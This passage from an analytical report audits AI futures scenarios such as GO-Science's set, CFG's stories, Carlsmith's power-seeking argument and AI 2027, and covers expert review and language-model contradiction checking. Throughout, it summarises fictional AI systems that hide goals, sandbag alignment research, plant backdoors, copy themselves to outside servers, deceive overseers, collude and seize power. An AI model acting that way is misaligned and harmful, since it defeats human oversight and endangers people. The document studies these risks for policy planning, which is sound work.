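Slow Burn and Open Frontier make a good comparison because GO-Science describes their AI systems in almost the same words. In both, the systems outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity but struggle with open-ended tasks, and skilled people are still better at strategy and setting goals. In Slow Burn, agents sometimes delete emails or fall under hackers' control, with "limited fallout". In Open Frontier, rogue systems have "accumulated resources, evaded shutdown, and scaled their capabilities over time".

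The investment cutbacks that limit safety research in Open Frontier also occur in Slow Burn, so they cannot explain the difference between the two scenarios.

Two other causes can explain the difference. First, open-weight models are almost as good as closed ones in Open Frontier, and they are harder to monitor. The distribution score is 5 in Open Frontier and 3 in Slow Burn (another annex gives 2, but it seems to be out of date). Second, organisations in Open Frontier often give their systems significant access and autonomy, while those in Slow Burn often refuse to. Most businesses in Slow Burn also rent their AI through the cloud. A cloud provider could presumably cut off a misbehaving system, although GO-Science does not make this connection.

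These differences explain why operators lose control more often, but only partly explain why the escaped systems then thrive. A system that is bad at open-ended tasks would struggle to survive for long while people tried to shut it down, and to grow it would need chips, which conflict in East Asia has made scarce. But it might steal computing power by hacking, and a vast number of copies might make up for the mistakes of each. Adding a sentence about rogue systems running on poorly protected servers would fill most of the gap.

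### Safe systems that people seldom overrule

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score and mostly the same description of what AI can do. In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks. In Transformation Economy, they keep the final say on major strategic decisions but "override AI less and less, gradually eroding human influence over decision-making".

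The summary of Transformation Economy emphasises jobs and national dependence, but GO-Science expects in the outlook to 2040 that people will become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. This is compatible with a Security score of 4, because the score measures whether systems stay within human control, not whether people still exercise that control.

Economic pressure drives AI adoption in both scenarios, so it cannot fully explain why they differ. They also differ in what limits adoption. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. In Transformation Economy, AI is far cheaper than a human worker, computing power is less of a limit, and firms accept legal risks because faster rivals are disrupting those that hesitate. These differences adequately explain the two outcomes, but they may not last. GO-Science warns that the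 barriers in Augmented Growth may stop applying to more and more occupations, and that world could then become something like Transformation Economy a few years later.

It is harder to explain why the systems in Transformation Economy are safe in the first place. According to the annex, security needs internationally agreed standards, but this scenario has the lowest possible score for cooperation. In Augmented Growth the cause is clear, because dangerous incidents prompt both safety research and international agreement. For Transformation Economy, GO-Science mentions only that technical research made significant progress. A reader could add that two American companies make the leading systems, so their internal rules might partly substitute for a treaty. That fits the rule that closed models have more safeguards, but GO-Science does not give this explanation itself. The verdict is "partly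 explained".

### Hidden goals in Take-Off

In Take-Off, the leading system has a goal of resisting human control, "inadvertently obtained through training, without human operators becoming aware". It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work.

The text explains the difference between the scenarios. AI has automated AI research, so progress is extremely fast. An arms race leads people to dismiss safety concerns, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check. All of these causes are absent from Transformation Economy or much weaker there. GO-Science applies the same rule in that scenario's outlook, where a sudden leap in capability after 2030 could make it harder to keep systems aligned.

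Take-Off and Transformation Economy could look much alike to the people living in them. The engineers in Take-Off see a system whose faults seem to respond to their fixes. Those in Transformation Economy see systems that generally behave well, but can verify the systems' reasoning only "to a certain extent". Transformation Economy also depends on the assumption that these partial checks would catch a deceptive system. This is plausible, since less capable systems are probably worse at deception, but GO-Science never states it.

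In the first edition of the set, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge had a Safety score of 4. Its system passes all the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it. Take-Off, which replaced that scenario, scores 1. The Government Office for Science says that the new score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and also covers themes from another old scenario. In effect, the score changed from describing how safe the system looks to describing how safe it is, so comparing the two numbers would suggest a collapse in safety that neither story describes.

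The editions also differ on how slow progress affects safety research. In AI Disappoints, from the first set, GO-Science wrote that slower development gave safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs. In Slow Burn, its closest successor, slower development comes with cutbacks that constrain their work. Both effects are possible, because researchers could have more time and less money. But the list of changes between the editions does not explain the switch, even though one of the main arguments for slowing AI down is that safety research could catch up.

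### A disagreement about weaker systems

One of the exclusion rules behind CFG's set seems to conflict with Open Frontier. The rule treats misalignment as a lesser concern where AI does not speed up AI research at least threefold, but the rogue systems in Open Frontier appear in a world where AI accelerates research without fully automating it.

The two positions probably contradict each other. GO-Science gives no figure for the speed-up from AI researchers in Open Frontier, and a threefold speed-up is much less than full automation. If the speed-up were more than threefold, CFG's rule would not apply and the positions would be compatible. But overall progress slows in that scenario, so AI researchers are somewhat unlikely to produce a gain that large.

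The nearest match to Open Frontier is Decentralised Mayhem, one of the two endings to the slowest scenario by Özcan and colleagues. An American company releases the weights of a capable model, with safeguards meant to survive tampering. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored versions spread online. Criminals use them against shops, logistics networks and local governments. The damage is serious, but it comes from people misusing the model, and Özcan and colleagues don't describe any system escaping its operators.

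CFG's view holds only if AI systems of this strength seldom pursue aims of their own, or would not get far if they did. In that case, their misalignment would show up as ordinary malfunctions. Open Frontier holds only if expert hacking skills and large numbers can make up for poor strategic judgement, and the world has enough unguarded computers for a rogue system to hide in.

Diplomacy, another story in the same European set, narrows the gap. In September 2027, a company releases an assistant called Nova. A user keeps telling it to make fast profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor it had planted in the company's systems months earlier, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and raises about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft. The company, US Cyber Command and the large cloud providers then shut the copies down. Özcan and colleagues do not say how much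 AI was speeding up research at that point, but the following year it was still automating only parts of that work.

Both sets allow for an AI system that escapes before research is fully automated. They differ more over whether people can then find and remove all its copies. Nova's copies ran on infrastructure that the authorities and cloud providers could reach, while an open-weight model could run on anyone's machines. This dispute is narrower than whether misalignment matters at low capability, and more useful, because researchers can test how well AI agents obtain computing power and survive attempts to remove them.

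Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, divides the question differently. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or pursue it too eagerly, but does not pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. If misalignment stays bounded, AI systems can monitor one another with little danger of collusion, and the monitors need not be weaker than the systems they watch. Nova's thefts roughly fit this description, since it was trying to make the profits its user wanted, although the earlier backdoor is harder to fit. The system in Take-Off is clearly working towards a secret goal of its own. Barak accepts that scheming could emerge as capabilities grow, and that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm where the stakes are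 high.

### Restricting access

These differences matter because a measure that prevents one disaster can cause another. Barak describes a choice between control, which keeps the best models in a few trusted hands to guard against terrorists or runaway systems, and distribution, which spreads them widely to guard against tyranny. In one of his examples, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China responds with a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

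The stories by Özcan and colleagues contain similar trade-offs. In Big AI, deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models, which helps a few companies consolidate power. In one ending, those companies threaten to leave the European market, and the EU weakens its data protection rules. In Diplomacy, the American and Chinese governments stop companies from releasing more capable models. In one ending, outside researchers fall behind because they cannot study the systems they are trying to align. In the other, the governments relax the ban after models become harder to jailbreak, and an international effort solves the problem of scheming. Because the endings differ for a stated reason, an official can learn from them that restrictions on release may need an exception for safety researchers.

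Open Frontier is less helpful because it gives an official no basis for choosing between two ways to prevent its rogue systems. GO-Science mentions both openness and autonomy without indicating which matters more. The official could restrict open-weight models, on the theory that openness let the systems escape. This would move the world towards Transformation Economy or Take-Off, where a few American organisations control the best AI. Or the official could limit what agents may do without human approval, on the theory that people gave them too much autonomy. That would slow adoption but would not concentrate power to the same degree.

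The case for restriction also depends on the assumption, made in Open Frontier, that attackers generally outpace defenders. Barak expects the reverse in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, because AI makes bugs easy to fix and could give even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to allow time for better defences. OpenAI stands to gain from wide deployment, which is a reason to examine his argument with care. But the argument exposes a gap in Open Frontier, which doesn't explain why openness should help attackers more than defenders who have the same models.

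Departments that adapt the scenarios can drop these questions entirely. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was sensible, because it wanted to study how the health system would cope with advanced AI, but a policy tested on these three scenarios isn't tested against the rogue open-weight systems of Open Frontier. The department also reinterpreted Security as whether governance frameworks can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". That definition doesn't require anyone to ask whether an AI system does what a hospital intends, or whether the hospital could switch it off.

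### Scenarios that contrast on purpose

One objection is that scenarios in a set are supposed to differ. Özcan and colleagues chose theirs partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for planning, and GO-Science wants its set to challenge what policymakers assume. Nobody knows how hard alignment is or whether slower progress would make AI safer. If every scenario in a set assumed the same answer, the set would depend on that answer being right.

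When a rule is disputed, scenario writers can vary it like any other uncertainty, as long as they tell readers which version each scenario uses. The baseline assumptions in the European set partly do this. For example, Diplomacy openly assumes that alignment proves difficult.

GO-Science has another reason to keep track of its rules, because it says the real future could move from one of its scenarios to another. Suppose the world resembles Transformation Economy in 2030 and Take-Off in 2033. People may have discovered by then that alignment was harder than they thought, but it can't have been easy in 2030 and hard in 2033 unless something about the systems changed.

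Stress tests of policies also depend on comparing assumptions across scenarios. If a policy succeeds in Transformation Economy and fails in Take-Off, the reason may be the arms race, which governments can try to prevent. The reason may instead be that the two scenarios make different assumptions about how well safety research works, in which case a treaty to end the race might not make the policy succeed.

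## Adversarial review by experts, games and language models

Adversarial review means instructing people or programs to find where a scenario fails. It is a way to uncover assumptions that the scenario's authors and auditors share and therefore overlook. Armed forces call a similar practice red-teaming. A peer reviewer who likes a paper overall may pass over one weak step, but an adversarial reviewer has to attack every step, including those that seem right.

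### A review protocol

A review of a scenario's control premises can have five steps:

1. The auditor sends each reviewer the scenario and a numbered list of its premises, including the implied ones. Reviewers work alone until they have all submitted their answers, so that one confident opinion doesn't shape the rest.
2. For every premise, each reviewer writes down a probability, assuming that the earlier premises hold, and the main reason for it. Reviewers also add any premises missing from the list.
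3. One reviewer takes the side of each important actor and looks for moves that would serve that actor better than the ones in the story. The AI system is one of these actors.
4. The authors answer every objection in writing. They change the text, explain why they won't, or mark the point as unresolved.
5. The authors publish the objections and replies together, and disclose any connections between themselves and the reviewers.

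If a story leaves open whether its AI system is aligned, the reviewer arguing the system's side should do so twice, once assuming it is aligned and once assuming it is not. In the invented scenario from earlier, regulators in June switch off a model that has copies in twelve countries. A misaligned model would have had good reason to hide more copies in May, while an aligned one might have helped the regulators. The writers would have to say whether the model was aligned, or show that the shutdown works in both cases.

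The AI Futures Project's post on scenario scrutiny contains good questions for reviewers. The simplest is "what happens next?", which is useful because many plans stop at the moment of success. The post quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to human-level general AI. A country that won by a year could hack its rival's laboratories, press for a worldwide ban, sell access to its systems, or just enjoy the economic growth until the rival caught up. These choices lead to very different worlds, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which one the winner would make.

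Asking the same question can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether it is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law making AI companies liable for damage might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the story, but it hardly affects the choice the company now faces. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could matter more in a story about misuse, where courts survive to enforce it. It suggests that supporters of such a policy ask how much they had to change their main scenario before the policy made a difference.

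Reviewers should also ask whether every actor is following its incentives (the equilibrium test described earlier), and then change one assumption at a time. For example, they could suppose that alignment is much harder than the author expects, that the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or that progress is slower and China has time to build its own chip industry. The first two raise separate questions about control, namely whether the system is aligned and whose instructions it follows. Changing the assumption about alignment would also have exposed the gap in the happier ending of Take-off.

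These questions can change a plan as well as a story. For example, the AI Futures Project fixed its treaty by adding an earlier crash programme to develop the missing verification technology. It reports that writing out the plan also changed its current policy priorities.

The post lists the method's drawbacks. Writing a detailed story can make its authors more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. Readers also can't tell from the story which assumptions would force a major change in it if they were false, and may spend their time arguing about trivial details. A premise list that marks these assumptions avoids much of the second problem.

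### Twelve reviews of one argument

The fullest public example of such a review concerns an argument rather than a story. In 2021, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joe Carlsmith, who worked there. The draft divides the danger into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. **Timelines:** By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them.
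2. **Incentives:** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures:** Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
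6. **Catastrophe:** That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate here because each one is conditional on the premises before it. Carlsmith's own six numbers give about 5%.

The reviewers filled in a 20-question form that asked, for each part of the argument, whether they found the reasoning persuasive and then how likely they thought the premise was. Carlsmith (2021) published the answers and some replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and later added more reviews, for a total of twelve. The table gives the estimates of ten reviewers, then Carlsmith's own, then the medians for 21 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) who reviewed the report in 2023.

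| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
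| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

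The other two reviewers did not give a separate probability for every premise. Nate Soares combined several premises and arrived at more than 77%, while an anonymous computer scientist left one premise blank and arrived at less than 0.001%.

The reviewers' overall figures differ enormously, and comparing their estimates for each premise shows where they disagree. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44% and Aschenbrenner's to about 0.5%, a ratio of more than 80. The two differ by a factor of almost five on disempowerment, three on timelines, and less than two on each of the other four premises. A discussion between them should therefore start with whether people could correct a system that had begun to seek power.

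The superforecasters' answers are even more informative for an audit of control, because they show a difference that a single figure for "risk from AI" would hide. The superforecasters are less confident than Carlsmith that AI systems will be aligned, but more confident that people will keep them controlled. They think alignment is more likely to prove difficult (58% against his 40%), yet they put disempowerment at 5% where he puts it at 40%. Their overall estimate is lower, a fifth of his, because they expect people to contain the damage.

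Several reviewers objected to the list of premises itself. Levinstein wanted it to cover the possibility that people hand over power voluntarily. Nanda wanted a separate premise about warning shots, meaning early accidents that alert people to the danger. Soares and Kokotajlo worried that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, since people hesitate to assign a very high probability to any step and forget routes that skip one. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is well above the product of the probabilities he gave the six premises. An auditor who only collected probabilities would have missed these objections, so the form needs space for comments.

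### Replies on record

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, shows the value of written replies most clearly. Aschenbrenner argued that society already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that competition keeps them in check. He expected the same with AI, because a rogue system would face many other advanced systems. If it tried to take over, governments could intercept shipments of chips and destroy its data centres. He thought only a system that deceived everyone for years, or became vastly more capable almost overnight, could avoid being stopped.

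Carlsmith replied that his argument did not require one system to take over the world. He asked readers to imagine several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while people lost the ability to compete with any of them. Competition among AI systems therefore protects people only if people, with the tools they control, remain competitive too.

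Carlsmith also separated three possibilities that Aschenbrenner had treated together. First, many systems could be misaligned for the same reason, that nobody had learned how to align them. Second, many could deceive people, each for its own purposes. Third, they could actively conspire. Carlsmith considered the first very plausible, and his argument did not depend on the third.

The exchange also revealed an unstated premise. Aschenbrenner expected narrow AI tools, such as cyber defence programs, to help people resist systems that plan strategically. Carlsmith answered that the planning systems would probably be more useful for science, strategy and persuasion, but agreed that this was an assumption, and "a good one to bring out explicitly, and to question".

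None of this brought their estimates much closer. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, although seven of the ten reviews he had published by then gave figures below his original 5%. He later wrote that the superforecasters' arguments had changed his mind only a little. Readers can judge whether he was right to keep his view, because they have the objections and many of his answers. The reviewers were not wholly independent, since Carlsmith's employer had invited them.

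### Counting reviewers

CFG consulted a larger group about its five scenarios but published much less of what they said. Its 20 experts came from academia, civil society and government. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep out commercial interests. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November. Others sent comments or joined calls until April 2025. CFG asked about plausibility, gaps and the main actors. It also asked specialists further questions, such as asking biosecurity experts whether advanced models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

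The published list has 18 names. Three are senior fellows at CFG, and two, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, belong to the AI Futures Project. CFG used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own and took ideas from an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. If those forecasts are wrong, these two reviewers are among the people least likely to notice. Both also reviewed Carlsmith's report. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means there are fewer independent opinions than reviews.

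CFG sorted the comments in internal notes and describes a few of the resulting changes, such as the second ending to its arms-race scenario, but it does not publish the objections it rejected. More than 100 people commented on *AI 2027*, but readers would also need to see their objections and the replies to judge how well the scenario withstood them.

### Playing the actors

A tabletop exercise is a game in which each participant plays an actor, such as a government or an AI company, and decides what that actor does. A facilitator then rules on the results. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises. The AI Futures Project notes that its exercise tends to produce stories roughly in equilibrium, because every participant pursues the goals of one role. A lone author chooses every actor's moves and can easily pick ones that suit the plot, whereas a player who sees a way out of a treaty will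 probably take it.

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races between players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but they also tested how robust those agreements were. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

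These findings are useful as a list of things to look for. For instance, a scenario in which a treaty holds for ten years without anyone testing it leaves out something that players repeatedly did. But the findings are weak evidence about what real governments would do, because the facilitators were summarising their own observations without a comparison group, and the players had no country or company to lose. The designers' assumptions also affect the results, since an agreement will often collapse if the game's rules make cheating profitable.

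The AI system is the hardest role to play. A person can adopt its goals but cannot come up with plans that only a superintelligence would, so the facilitator has to decide how well the AI's attempts at persuasion or hacking work. That decision largely determines whether people in the game can stop the system. An auditor using a game as evidence about control should ask for the facilitator's rules and record them as premises.

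A game can also test a single turning point. The auditor could start several groups at the meeting in *AI 2027* where the company decides whether to shelve its model, and tell the players only what their characters know. If every group chose to shelve it, *AI 2027* would need to explain why its characters chose differently in the racing branch. Real executives might still choose as the characters did, because their money and careers would be at stake.

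### Experiments on structured challenge

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether organised disagreement improves decisions. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategic problem. Some groups sought consensus, some had a devil's advocate criticise the proposal, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which one side makes a plan and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

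Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions produced by both forms of conflict above those produced by consensus. Dialectical inquiry was the best of the three at bringing out good assumptions, which is the main purpose of an audit. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. The experiment used students and a set problem, so it is only indirect evidence about experts reviewing a scenario. But it suggests that a reviewer should criticise a premise and also sketch how the story would go if the opposite were true.

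Dissent seems to work better when it is sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), compared groups containing someone who really held a minority view with groups in which someone had been told to argue for one. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate they tested. An auditor who wants to hear the case that AI will spread slowly, for example, should therefore try to recruit someone who believes it before asking a colleague to argue for it. No human can sincerely represent the AI system's side, so the auditor has to assign that role.

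More structure does not always help. Intelligence agencies teach a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses and evidence, marks which items of evidence are inconsistent with which hypotheses, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like an assumption table, the grid forces people to fill in every cell.

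Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. All the analysts worked on a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities, and wrote down how they reached their conclusions. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The sample was small and the problem artificial, and longer training might have produced better results. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that filling in a grid improves an analyst's judgment.

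Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, also found no gain in accuracy from the technique. But when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then combined several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. Combining answers only helps if people make different mistakes, so reviewers work alone in the first step of the protocol. Averaging suits questions with a known answer better than disputes like the one over Carlsmith's premises, where it would hide the disagreement the auditor is looking for.

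### Finding contradictions with language models

A text with 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs. No human reviewer will compare them all, so this is an obvious job for a language model. Models have rapidly become better at finding inconsistencies, although almost all the evidence comes from tests on fiction.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether language models could detect contradictions in stories. The researchers took a fact from the first part of a story, rewrote the later parts as if the fact were false, and joined them to the original opening. People then checked that the result contained an error. On stories averaging 731 words, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged correctly whether there was an error 76% of the time, the same as the English undergraduates. On fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words, the best model managed 61%, where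 guessing would have given about 50%. Giving models more time to reason usually helped little. People mostly failed by overlooking details, while models also reported errors that weren't there, for example by miscounting the characters still alive.

A year later, Li and colleagues reported that their automated checker had found 550 of the 1,000 errors planted in their stories, against 171 for the two novelists. About 12% of its reports did not match a planted error. The checker looks for one category of error at a time, compares suspicious passages in pairs, and must quote both in its report. The comparison with the novelists somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because another language model had planted the errors and the novelists were reading fast. The checker also cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise, such as the late discovery that a trusted character was lying.

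The latest test used much longer texts. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with up to about 101,000 words between the two statements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 contradictions, regardless of the distance between the statements, and put 119 in the right category. A weaker model had found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones, so an auditor cannot assume that every model can reliably find contradictions in long texts.

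Wan and Chen point out that the planted contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so the test doesn't show whether the model can find subtle ones. The model also raised many false alarms. The researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, and the model reported six of them (25%) as the kind of contradiction under test. If an auditor gave such a model 200 pairs of passages, of which five really conflicted, it would probably find all five and also report about 49 harmless pairs. Somebody would have to read every report. The false-alarm rate might be lower for ordinary passages, since the inserted statements stood out from the text around them.

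Task setup matters almost as much as the model. When Wan and Chen had a model list all the contradictions in whole stories, a fivefold increase in length raised the number reported per story from 3.7 to only 9.3. The model was probably stopping long before it had found them all. They therefore asked for errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, while letting the model use everything earlier as evidence. An auditor can do the same for each chapter in turn. In another trial, one instruction referred to a marker missing from the text. Adding the marker raised the share of confirmed errors that the model found from about 38% to about 91%.

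A second pass can remove some of the false alarms. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) includes a prompt for re-examining reported conflicts without assuming the first report was right, and for keeping only the smallest set of claims that the text clearly supports. Under one of its rules, the model rejects any claim that depends only on a "missing bridge detail". This would be a mistake in a scenario audit, because the missing detail may be the cause of a change, such as how a laboratory became able to verify alignment. An auditor should ask for contradictions and unexplained changes in separate lists, and apply this rule only to the contradictions.

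### Notes that drift

Models can also fill in an assumption table, but an error in the table may then spread. In one method Wan and Chen tested, a model writing a long story rewrote a summary after each chapter. In one story, a magic stone sang in chapters 2 and 3, the summary later described it as humming, and chapter 8 then described it as singing for the first time in ages. In another, a character's birth year changed from 1961 to "approximately 1963" in the summary, and then to 1963 in the story.

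In the second method, the model kept separate entries for characters and events. This prevented much of the drift but could make a mistake permanent. In one story, a bishop's name changed from Armitage to Haldane in chapter 4. The model recorded the new name, and every later chapter that mentioned him used it, because nothing compared the new entry with the earlier text.

An audit could go wrong in the same ways. If a model summarises "researchers think the system is probably aligned" as "the system is aligned", the next comparison will report a false contradiction or miss a real one. The quotation column guards against this only if somebody checks it. A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the scenario, and a person can then check that the entry means the same as the quotation.

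### Asking models for judgment

Many parts of an audit require judgments about the world that the text alone can't help with. One way to assess a model's judgment is to check whether its probabilities are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could win from the model without risk. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. For each party, a trader could sell the model a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. The researchers found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

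An auditor could ask a language model to estimate the probability of a scenario's premises, both separately and together. If the model gives a treaty with working inspections a higher probability than a treaty with or without them, the auditor should disregard both estimates. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the estimates are good, because estimates can be consistent and still wrong, just as a consistent scenario can be very unlikely.

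Another option is to have a model play a whole panel, as Ross and Ross did for the energy transition in Germany. A model can score far more pairs than a human panel would have patience for, and can repeat the exercise whenever an assumption changes. But if one model plays every expert, they all share its blind spots. Their agreement is more like one person repeating an opinion than separate reviewers agreeing, and averaging their answers will not remove shared errors.

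The most direct evidence on whether models can match expert judgment about AI safety is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If the model judged each pair once, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 25. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it.

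Research proposals differ from scenarios, and the human figure shows that people also disagree about which proposals are good. Still, judging whether an alignment premise is plausible seems more like comparing two proposals than like noticing that a bishop's name has changed. Until someone tests models directly on scenario premises, auditors have little reason to trust the models' judgments of plausibility.

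### Which steps to give a model

A good current model can be trusted to search a scenario for explicit contradictions and to collect every passage about a given system or date, provided that it quotes its evidence and a person reads what it reports. It can also draft the table of dated claims. Before relying on the model, the auditor should plant errors in a copy of the scenario and count how many it finds. The errors should include unexplained changes and conflicts among three premises, because published tests provide little evidence on either. The auditor should also add pairs of statements that don't conflict, to measure false alarms.

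A language model can usefully suggest implied premises, missing causes and better moves for each actor. A reviewer can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes, and a good one may reveal something that everyone on the panel took for granted. People should decide which suggestions to accept and judge how likely the premises are, which ones the scenario depends on, whether a stated cause is strong enough, and whether the authors have answered an objection.

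A misaligned model reviewing a scenario might also have a motive to pass over a weak argument for trusting AI systems, just as the leading model in *AI 2027* lies about research that could expose its misalignment. Using models from several developers would help if only one of them were misaligned. It would help less in the case that worried Carlsmith, where nobody knows how to align such systems and every developer's model is misaligned for the same reason. Human reviewers should therefore also read a sample of the passages in which the models found nothing wrong.

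## An audit of AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander. Fifteen months later they published *AI 2040* with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Because nearly the same team wrote both, an auditor can check the texts against each other as well as separately. The verdicts below are interpretations, except those given by a critic or one of the writers, and readers can check them against the quoted passages.

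### The story up to the vote

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. The company OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there, but cannot tell whether it would try. China steals Agent-2 in February.

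In AI 2027, Agent-3 arrives in March. It reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, whereas earlier models reasoned in English. By June, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. Agent-4 arrives in September, and its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the Spec, OpenBrain's document of goals and rules for its models, as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

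Tests suggest that Agent-4 is quietly holding back on alignment research, and worried researchers write a memo. In October somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months. During 2028 Agent-5 transforms the economy and persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces both. Consensus-1 serves neither country, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone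 with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that connects Agent-4's copies, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of more transparent models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, the last of which is superintelligent by April 2028. The government also gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In July, Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, negotiate a treaty. By 2030, poverty is disappearing and a bloodless coup has led to elections in China.

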